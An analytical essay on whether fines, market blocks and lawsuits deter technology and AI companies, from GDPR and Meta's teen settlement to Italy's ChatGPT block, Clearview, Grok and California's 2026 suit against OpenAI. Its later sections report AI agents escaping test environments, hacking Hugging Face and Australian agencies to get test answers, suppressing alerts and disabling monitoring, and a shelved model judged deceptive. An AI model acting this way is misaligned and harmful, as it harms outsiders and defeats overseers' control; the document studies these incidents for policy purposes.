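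*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) comes closer to measuring behaviour, although it studies the arrival of the GDPR and not individual fines. It tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of the year, the overall reduction had disappeared. Use remained lower only for advertising suppliers, the category that regulators were examining most closely.

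The first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google, came in January 2019, so the websites were reacting to the threat of fines, and they mostly relaxed when none arrived. The paper mills did much the same when their regulators became less active. Companies covered by SB 53 may do so too if California's attorney general brings no case under it for a few years.

### Meta's 2026 settlement over teenagers

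American states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for children, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. A trial began in California on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg testified, Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

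Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years in a settlement over teen social media use. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only $12 billion of the main settlement is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Spread evenly, that is $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Facebook's 2019 penalty was larger relative to its revenue at the time, and the company could not pay it in instalments. Florida's attorney general, who stayed out of the deal, called the sum "peanuts", according to KTVU's *See list*. Meta's shares rose 2.3% on the announcement, according to Reuters, cited by Techopedia.

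The required changes are much more specific than those in the FTC's orders. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also silence notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, offer teenagers a feed not personalised by an algorithm, and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. Anyone with a teenager's account could check several of these changes, which makes them easier to enforce than a duty to run a "reasonable" programme.

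The threat of a huge penalty seems to have persuaded Meta to accept these terms. Losing could have cost it as much as $1.4 trillion. If Meta cared only about the average cost, paying $12 billion made sense if the chance of that outcome exceeded about 1%. A judge would probably have reduced the sum. A cut as deep as the one in New Mexico would have left about $160 billion, and settling would then have been cheaper if the chance of losing exceeded about 8%. The product changes also have a cost, so the real threshold was higher. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement proves "the prospect of paying real money works". The settlement supports only the narrower claim that the prospect of paying can make a company accept a conduct order it had resisted for years.

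No one yet knows whether the order will protect teenagers. Meta has until about late February 2027 to make the changes, and an expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) said a determined teenager will find ways around them. The settlement does not cover infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user reaches the bottom of the page. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding and the public will probably never see the reports. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, wants somebody other than Meta to measure how much harm young people experience.

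Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, Meta will pay the remaining $5 billion or so, cut the daily limit to one hour and extend the night block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is self-serving, but Han's model of a race has the same problem, because a sanction that slows one competitor may just help another win. A regulator could make the strictest terms of a settlement with a frontier developer, such as a longer testing period before each release, take effect once rivals accept them too. However, a single holdout can keep those terms from ever applying.

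On 14 October 2026, seven weeks after the Meta settlement, eight state attorneys general filed cases against OpenAI, accusing it of making false safety claims and collecting children's data without proper consent. All eight had joined the settlement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims closely resemble those against Meta, and suggests that the settlement may have "whetted the appetite" of the states.

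The Meta settlement probably encouraged the October suits, but it was not the only cause. Florida, which was not a party to the settlement, had already sued OpenAI on similar grounds in June, before Meta settled. The October suits also cite the Hugging Face attack, which had nothing to do with social media. The Meta case gave the states tested legal arguments and evidence that a very rich company would rather pay than let a jury decide. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the "5-7 years" that social media companies had taken to work out how to treat children. If she is right, the settlement will deter AI companies mainly by making the next lawsuit more likely.

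## AI companies after fines and bans, 2022 to 2026

Some regulators have acted against AI companies much faster than the FTC acted against Facebook. Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, blocked ChatGPT four months after OpenAI released it. European authorities have since fined OpenAI, Clearview AI (a facial recognition company) and the makers of two companion chatbots, and several governments intervened when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Of these companies, only OpenAI and xAI are frontier developers. Most of the cases concern privacy or sexual content, where a company can often satisfy a regulator by adding a form or a filter.

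### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of some subscribers. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI took it offline there.

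On 11 April, the Garante set its terms for lifting the ban, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later reviewed the case. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, four weeks after it had gone offline. OpenAI had made its privacy policy and its opt-out form for users easier to find, and had added a form that let people across the EU object to the company training models on their data, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also began asking users in Italy, the only EU country that had blocked the service, to confirm their age.

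OpenAI quickly met the conditions for returning to the Italian market, but it seems to have been less diligent about a demand that fell due after its return. The Garante had told it to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, and later accused it of failing to do so. No court has ruled on the accusation.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, decided the case that November and announced the result on 20 December. It fined the company €15 million, about a day and a half of its 2024 revenue, and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first over generative AI under the EU's privacy law. The Garante had found that OpenAI failed to report the March 2023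 breach, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told users too little about how it used their data, and had no system for checking their ages.

OpenAI challenged the €15 million fine in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended it on condition that the company obtain a guarantee for the full amount from a bank or insurer. The publicity campaign was also on hold during the case. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the regulator's whole decision and released the guarantee, so OpenAI paid none of the fine.

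The Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the charges, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main European office. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The court held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but had to hand all of it to Ireland once the Dublin office was recognised, because competence is determined on the date of the final decision.

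A company can therefore change regulators in the middle of a case. The headline of PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) presents this as a deliberate manoeuvre, but the dates don't settle whether it was. OpenAI had set up the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block, and many American technology companies have their European base in Dublin. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the authority's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. The same move would not work under the AI Act, because the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

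It is hard to find anything OpenAI changed because of the fine. One of the complaints was about age checks, and in September 2025, nine months after the fine, the company announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. The more likely reason is that the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier. Other developers can't have learned much from the fine either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the decision disappeared from the Garante's website after the suspension.

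The block cost OpenAI far less than the fine would have. OpenAI complained in 2024 that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which puts that revenue at about €750,000. ChatGPT's paid version launched on 1 February 2023, two months before the block. If OpenAI earned all of the €750,000 in those two months, four weeks offline cost it roughly €360,000, about a fortieth of the fine.

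OpenAI probably acted so quickly because it feared that other countries would copy Italy, since lost Italian sales do not explain its speed. Europe's privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the block, and a ban across the EU would have been a serious problem for a company trying to grow as fast as possible. The changes were also easy to make. OpenAI did not have to retrain or delay a model, so we cannot tell from this episode whether a block would have got it to make harder changes.

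The law also makes it easier for national authorities to block a service than to fine its provider. Under the GDPR, any national authority can take provisional measures for up to three months when it sees an urgent need to protect people, even if another country's authority leads the case. After the Rome judgment, the Garante could probably still block ChatGPT in an emergency, but it would have to leave most fines to the Irish regulator.

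### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Five European authorities have found that it broke privacy law.

| Authority | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order that came with it |
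| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

The EU fines come to almost €96 million, excluding the further Dutch penalties. When the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, it said the EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines or bans. Clearview had contested only the British fine. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because Clearview's customers were all foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

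Unlike Shavell's judgment-proof companies, which have too little money to pay, Clearview may well have had some money but kept it where the regulators could not reach it. It has no office in the EU, and American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. The deterrent effect is much the same, because the probability of paying is close to zero.

A regulator in this position can penalise the customers it can reach. Sweden's privacy authority fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 because officers had used Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect heavy fines. Such penalties limit Clearview's sales but don't remove the photographs already in its database. Regulators can also pursue the company's managers. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally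 liable, and noyb's complaint names the managers, who might then face arrest when they travel to Europe. Coffee's case for pursuing individuals is even stronger here, because even the company doesn't pay the fine.

Regulators cannot deter Clearview by threatening its access to the EU market, because it does not sell there. The French authority ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France and delete those it had, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after the first two months, but Clearview ignored this as well.

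Clearview made concessions in the United States. To settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it agreed in 2022 to permanently stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, and to stay out of Illinois policing for five years. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the victims a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $52 million, because the company could not afford to pay them in cash. The victims therefore gain if Clearview prospers. European authorities imposed larger sums in fines but got nothing from the company.

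Most frontier developers have a larger presence in Europe than Clearview. OpenAI, Google and Meta, for example, have Irish subsidiaries and many paying customers there. Regulators are more likely to have the problem they had with Clearview when a company trains a capable model outside Europe and lets anyone download it.

### Grok's sexualised images

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The fine was for misleading verification badges and a lack of openness about advertising and data. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that on 29 December xAI launched an image-editing feature for Grok, the chatbot built into X. Users soon had Grok undress people in photographs, including children. The fine concerned quite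 different conduct, but it evidently did not make Musk's companies cautious about the launch.

There were warning signs inside the companies. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its platform and that none of them mentioned Grok. She also cites internal documents, reported in the press, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or roughly 28 to 42 million per team member. By one count she cites, Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

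X first responded by warning users in early January that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the 9th to explain itself. On the 9th, X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom called this a "welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

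The main restriction therefore came 16 days after the launch and nine days after Ofcom's first contact, before anyone had imposed a fine. It is unclear how much the two national blocks contributed, because X was also facing public outrage and a regulator that could do it much more harm. Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw, or to have internet providers block the site in Britain. X had taken its first, weaker step before either country blocked Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X described its new safeguards.

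The fix came quickly but was incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit fakes that were still online. After a company announces a restriction, which can take only a day, a regulator may need months to establish whether it works.

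### A Dutch court and slower regulators

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, 2026). xAI's lawyers argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did (Cyprus Mail, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images*, 2026). They also pointed to the January restrictions. The judge accepted that X had done some work, but thought Offlimits had shown it was unclear whether the changes were working (The Record, *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*).

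On 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam court banned Grok from generating undressed images of residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from generating sexual images of children there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok can still be misused this way, and required X and xAI, Grok's developer, to explain in writing to Offlimits how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty for noncompliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order in effect bans the function worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives.

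Unlike a fine for past conduct, the daily penalty gives the companies a reason to comply, because they owe more for each day of delay. But the penalty stops growing after 100 days. PPC Land reports that this cap applies to each of the three defendants separately, which would bring the maximum to €30 million. A company that valued the feature at more than that could in theory ignore the order, though Offlimits could then go back to court for a higher penalty.

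Regulators had reached no final decision on the images by late 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom had to drop xAI from its inquiry in February because the company fell outside its jurisdiction, and it continued with X alone. It tested Grok with its own accounts in February and March. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's page on the case, listed the investigation as open in mid-October, with no finding or fine. Ofcom must issue provisional findings and let X respond before it can impose a fine. The European Commission, which opened its own investigation in January, had not decided by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article.

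During its inquiry, Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X. The company fixed this immediately when Ofcom's staff raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. As with Google's advertising contracts, the threat of a penalty was enough where the change required little of the company. X may also have been glad to concede a small point in exchange for a narrower investigation.

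The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, and Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI-generated nude images, the first such US law, but a federal judge left it in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

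In the EU, a ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing one. She is probably right that large platforms already had to assess and reduce this risk. But a clear ban is easier to enforce than a duty to manage risks, because X can argue for years about whether its safeguards were good enough, while it would find it much harder to dispute whether Grok undressed someone.

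### Replika and Character.AI

Replika is a chatbot that many people treat as a friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned Replika's American developer, Luka, from processing Italian users' data. Its main reason was that the app did nothing to keep children away from sexual conversations. Luka removed sexual role-play for users everywhere at about the same time. In late March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February, many of whom had been distressed to lose it. The timing suggests that the ban contributed to the removal but does not prove it. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met conditions including age checks.

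In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for the original violations. It also found that the age checks Luka had added since the ban were still inadequate. The ban, like the one on ChatGPT, had got a quick response, but the part that mattered most for children was still deficient two years later. Most regulators don't check for this once a service is back online.

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, was fined €158,000 in July 2026. The fine cannot have caused the company's most drastic change, which came nine months earlier. In October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat within a month. Families had been suing it since 2024 over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and the FTC had begun asking questions in September 2025. The company cited regulators' questions and news reports when it explained the decision.

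Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the service would close if nobody made an acceptable offer. In its court papers, it cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

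The fine was about $180,000, less than 0.4% of that debt, so it did not cause the bankruptcy. The lawsuits may have contributed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) emphasises the families' claims, while Law360 puts development costs first. A company that was already losing money has some interest in blaming lawyers and regulators for its failure.

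The bankruptcy is also an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If Disney's $20 million were the final price and all of it went to creditors, they would get at most 40 cents per dollar owed, and families with unresolved claims may have to share in that. Even so, the prospect of liability influenced Character.AI while it still hoped to survive, since it had given up its teenage users a year earlier even though this clearly hurt its growth.

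### Do threats to market access change products faster?

The table leaves out the actions still before regulators and courts, except for Grok, where the product changed before anyone had decided the case.

| Case | Sanction or threat | Speed of change | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | National block | Four weeks | Objection form stayed; OpenAI allegedly neglected the media campaign |
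| ChatGPT in Italy, 2024 | €15 million fine and publicity campaign | No change clearly due to it | Court annulled both in 2026 |
| Clearview in the EU, from 2022 | Almost €96 million in fines, orders to delete data | None by October 2025 | Nothing to last |
| Clearview in the US, 2022 | Settlement of a lawsuit | Immediate limits on customers | Permanent for most private customers, five years for Illinois police |
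| Replika in Italy, 2023 | National block | Weeks to months | Age checks still inadequate in 2025 |
| Grok, January 2026 | Two national blocks, investigations, possible fines | 16 days after launch | Reporters kept finding gaps |
| Character.AI, July 2026 | €158,000 fine | Main change came nine months earlier | Bankruptcy three months later |

In these cases, companies made changes within weeks of being blocked, but changed little or nothing after being fined. The two Italian actions against OpenAI are the most useful comparison because they involved the same company, the same regulator and much of the same conduct. Even this comparison is biased against the fine, however. The Garante attached a list of conditions to the block, so OpenAI could see exactly what it had to do to restore service. The fine mostly punished conduct from 2022 and 2023, some of which OpenAI had already corrected.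 It required no changes to the product, so it should not have been expected to produce any quickly.

The cases are also a biased sample. Regulators have mostly blocked consumer products at the height of a scandal, when the company had other reasons to act and the remedy was cheap. A block also only works if the company wants to return to the market. Before the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, its developer had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, however, DeepSeek suspended new downloads that February and returned in April with a revised privacy policy. Counting the Italian block as a failure makes the record of blocks noticeably less impressive, and there are so few cases that one or two more could change it again.

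The fines were also small. The largest on a frontier developer was €15 million, and OpenAI never paid it. The fines that failed were small, late or impossible to collect, so their failure doesn't show that fines are ineffective in general. Nobody has yet seen how an AI company responds to a fine of 3% of its turnover that a court has upheld.

Companies may respond quickly to penalties that keep growing until they comply. A block loses a company more users each day, and a daily fine, such as the one the Commission threatened before Google changed its shopping results, increases what it owes. France's daily penalty failed to change Clearview's behavior only because France could not collect it. If so, regulators do not have to choose between blocks and fines. A block also depends on the threat of a fine, because without one OpenAI could have left ChatGPT running in Italy.

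A block also affects only products that people in a country can use, which is a greater weakness for frontier developers than for the companies in the table. When OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July 2026, they were not a product on the market in Italy or anywhere else. A regulator could still threaten to block the developer's chatbot until its laboratory was safer, but it would be punishing one activity to change another, and its own citizens would lose the chatbot in the meantime. None of the regulators in these cases tried that.

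## Frontier developers under investigation in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led American and European authorities to investigate how frontier developers test models they have not released. By early December nobody had fined a developer or won a court order over the attack. The record so far shows how OpenAI behaves when it might face a penalty, which is weaker evidence about deterrence than its behaviour after paying one would be.

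OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test of how well experimental models could hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and found that they had opened five customer datasets.

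| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Its test models entered the websites of four Australian agencies | Florida sued over ChatGPT (1 June) |
| July | Announced the Hugging Face attack (21 July) | – |
| August | Found the Australian intrusions (mid-August), asked California to extend SB 53 (21 August), announced new safeguards (26 August) | The European Commission gained the power to fine developers (2 August) and its AI Office sent its first information requests (24 August) |
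| September | Told the Australian agencies (10–24 September), shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September), apologised to Australia | California announced an investigation and served a subpoena (30 September) |
| October | Reported that its agents had disabled monitoring | Eight states sued (14 October), and the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | California sued (16 November) |

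### What explains OpenAI's changes

The new safeguards of 26 August were the change most closely related to the attack. OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. The attack is the most likely reason for these changes. OpenAI's agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure, so it had good reason to fix the problem even without pressure from regulators. California had not yet announced its investigation. The AI Office had sent its first information requests two days earlier, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have planned new test environments in that time. The Commission's new power to fine may have sped up the work.

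It is unclear how much safer the tests have become. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, so more monitoring of the same kind may achieve less than it appears to.

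OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, is weaker evidence of a change in conduct. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not an AI agent sending the police a false report, as an Anthropic model allegedly did in Philadelphia.

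OpenAI gave up little by making the request. Some new rule was likely after July, and a company gains by helping to write such a rule, especially if it will also bind competitors. Asking California to extend the law to models in testing also implies that the existing law does not cover them, which is convenient for a company that might be sued. OpenAI may still have been sincere, but lobbying for a rule does not carry the burden of complying with it.

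Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, before any authority had imposed a penalty. Perhaps they searched their own records after reading about Hugging Face, or wanted to publish before a journalist did. Either way, news of an accident changed what other developers disclosed, and any later comparison of disclosures before and after California's lawsuit will need to allow for this.

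OpenAI was slower to give warning in Australia. One of its models was asked how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When it couldn't find the figure, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and took internal files and login details, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while rechecking old training runs because of Hugging Face. It told the first two agencies on 10 September and the last on 24 September, four to six weeks after the discovery. SB 53 allows 15 days for the incidents it covers.

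OpenAI apologized within days of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, making the Medicare intrusion public. It had already known about the intrusion for over a month, so the new factor was the publicity. Customers may have mattered too, because OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cybersecurity fund. It promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better rules for reporting such cases. The July attack led to the discovery of the intrusion, because nobody would have rechecked the June training runs so soon without it. The attack therefore raised the share of incidents that OpenAI detects.

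OpenAI had publicly disclosed 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). By 16 November it had publicly disclosed 27, about a third of the more than 80 losses of control that it had detected and admitted to the California Attorney General's office.

The figure of 80 is the clearest effect of legal pressure in this sequence, since OpenAI gave it to investigators but had not published it. The eight extra disclosures are harder to interpret. They came after the subpoena, but OpenAI was still reviewing old runs and may have been publishing cases as it found them. The dates of the first 19 cases don't show whether its tests became safer after July. There could be few recent cases because containment improved or because the review had not yet reached the recent runs.

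### The shelved model

OpenAI made the costliest change when it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

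If a new model adds a tenth to sales, as assumed earlier, a month's delay would have cost OpenAI about $104 million. That is about a hundred times the maximum fine for a violation under SB 53, so the fine cannot explain the decision by itself.

Other threats were larger. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with particular incidents. A second attack by a model that had failed its own safety tests would also have been very hard to defend in court.

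A simpler explanation is that a deceptive model might have sold badly, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions. OpenAI's staff may also just have thought the model was dangerous. All of these reasons would have led to the same decision, and only the company's internal records could show which of them was decisive. If California's lawsuit reaches the stage where the two sides must exchange documents, it could produce the kind of evidence that studies of deterrence among frontier developers lack.

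### California's complaint

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued less than seven weeks later, moving much faster than the FTC, which took more than six years in the Facebook case.

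The first of the suit's two legal claims is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI described its tests as strictly controlled and constantly watched, but deliberately left safeguards out of experimental models, broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove this, the state can compare what OpenAI told people with what it did.

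The second claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Courts have long applied it to hazards such as pollution. Bonta argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. In Becker's terms, the state wants OpenAI to bear the harm *h* that its tests impose on outsiders.

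The nuisance claim suits a case about unreleased models because it doesn't require a customer to have bought anything. But a judge has to accept that careless AI testing resembles the older hazards that nuisance law covers. OpenAI will probably argue that a few intrusions into particular websites do not injure the whole community.

California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, OpenAI expected that withholding details would hurt it less than handing them over. Its lawyers may have had a defensible reason, since a detailed list of 80 incidents would also help everyone else suing the company. Deterrence theory predicts that companies will withhold information where self-reporting exposes them to private lawsuits.

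California's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", but its complaint against OpenAI counts more than 80 losses of control and describes only some as attacks on outsiders (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). "Loss of control" would cover both an agent getting past a restriction inside OpenAI's own network and an agent stealing data from a hospital. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

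Besides civil penalties, California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. Such orders could determine how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, and could cost far more than the penalties. If a judge forbade tests of hacking ability on any machine with an internet connection, OpenAI might have to rebuild part of its research system, and slower testing could delay every later model.

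The demand for profits fits deterrence theory better than a fixed fine does, because it removes the gain that made the violation attractive. But that gain is hard to calculate. OpenAI earned nothing directly from attacking Hugging Face. It may have saved money and time by testing in a less secure environment, but a court would have to estimate how much of its later revenue came from those savings.

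### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an extensive effort since July to understand and correct its models' behaviour. He cited technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had cooperated with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. That claim is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

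He mainly objected that California had singled out OpenAI for a problem shared by "every major AI lab", a phrase quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The facts partly support him. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breakouts, and four days before California sued, four campaigning groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which their models had acted without human intervention.

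OpenAI may have misled people about its own precautions even if other companies have the same problem, but the problem's spread matters more for deterrence. If California wins an order that slows OpenAI's testing while Google and Anthropic carry on as before, the total risk might hardly change, as in Han's model of a race. However, paper mills improved when their regulator fined a single neighbouring mill. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the rest of the industry, and if OpenAI's rivals take this seriously, it matters less that OpenAI was the first target.

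The groups are suing for an injunction against all five companies at once, which would avoid the problem. They cannot collect civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law reserves for public prosecutors.

### What counts as a violation

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The maximum penalty therefore depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

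| What the court counts | One defendant | Two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 27 publicly reported incidents | $67,500 | $135,000 |
| 80 losses of control | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| 1 million misled users | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 900 million weekly ChatGPT users | $2.25 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

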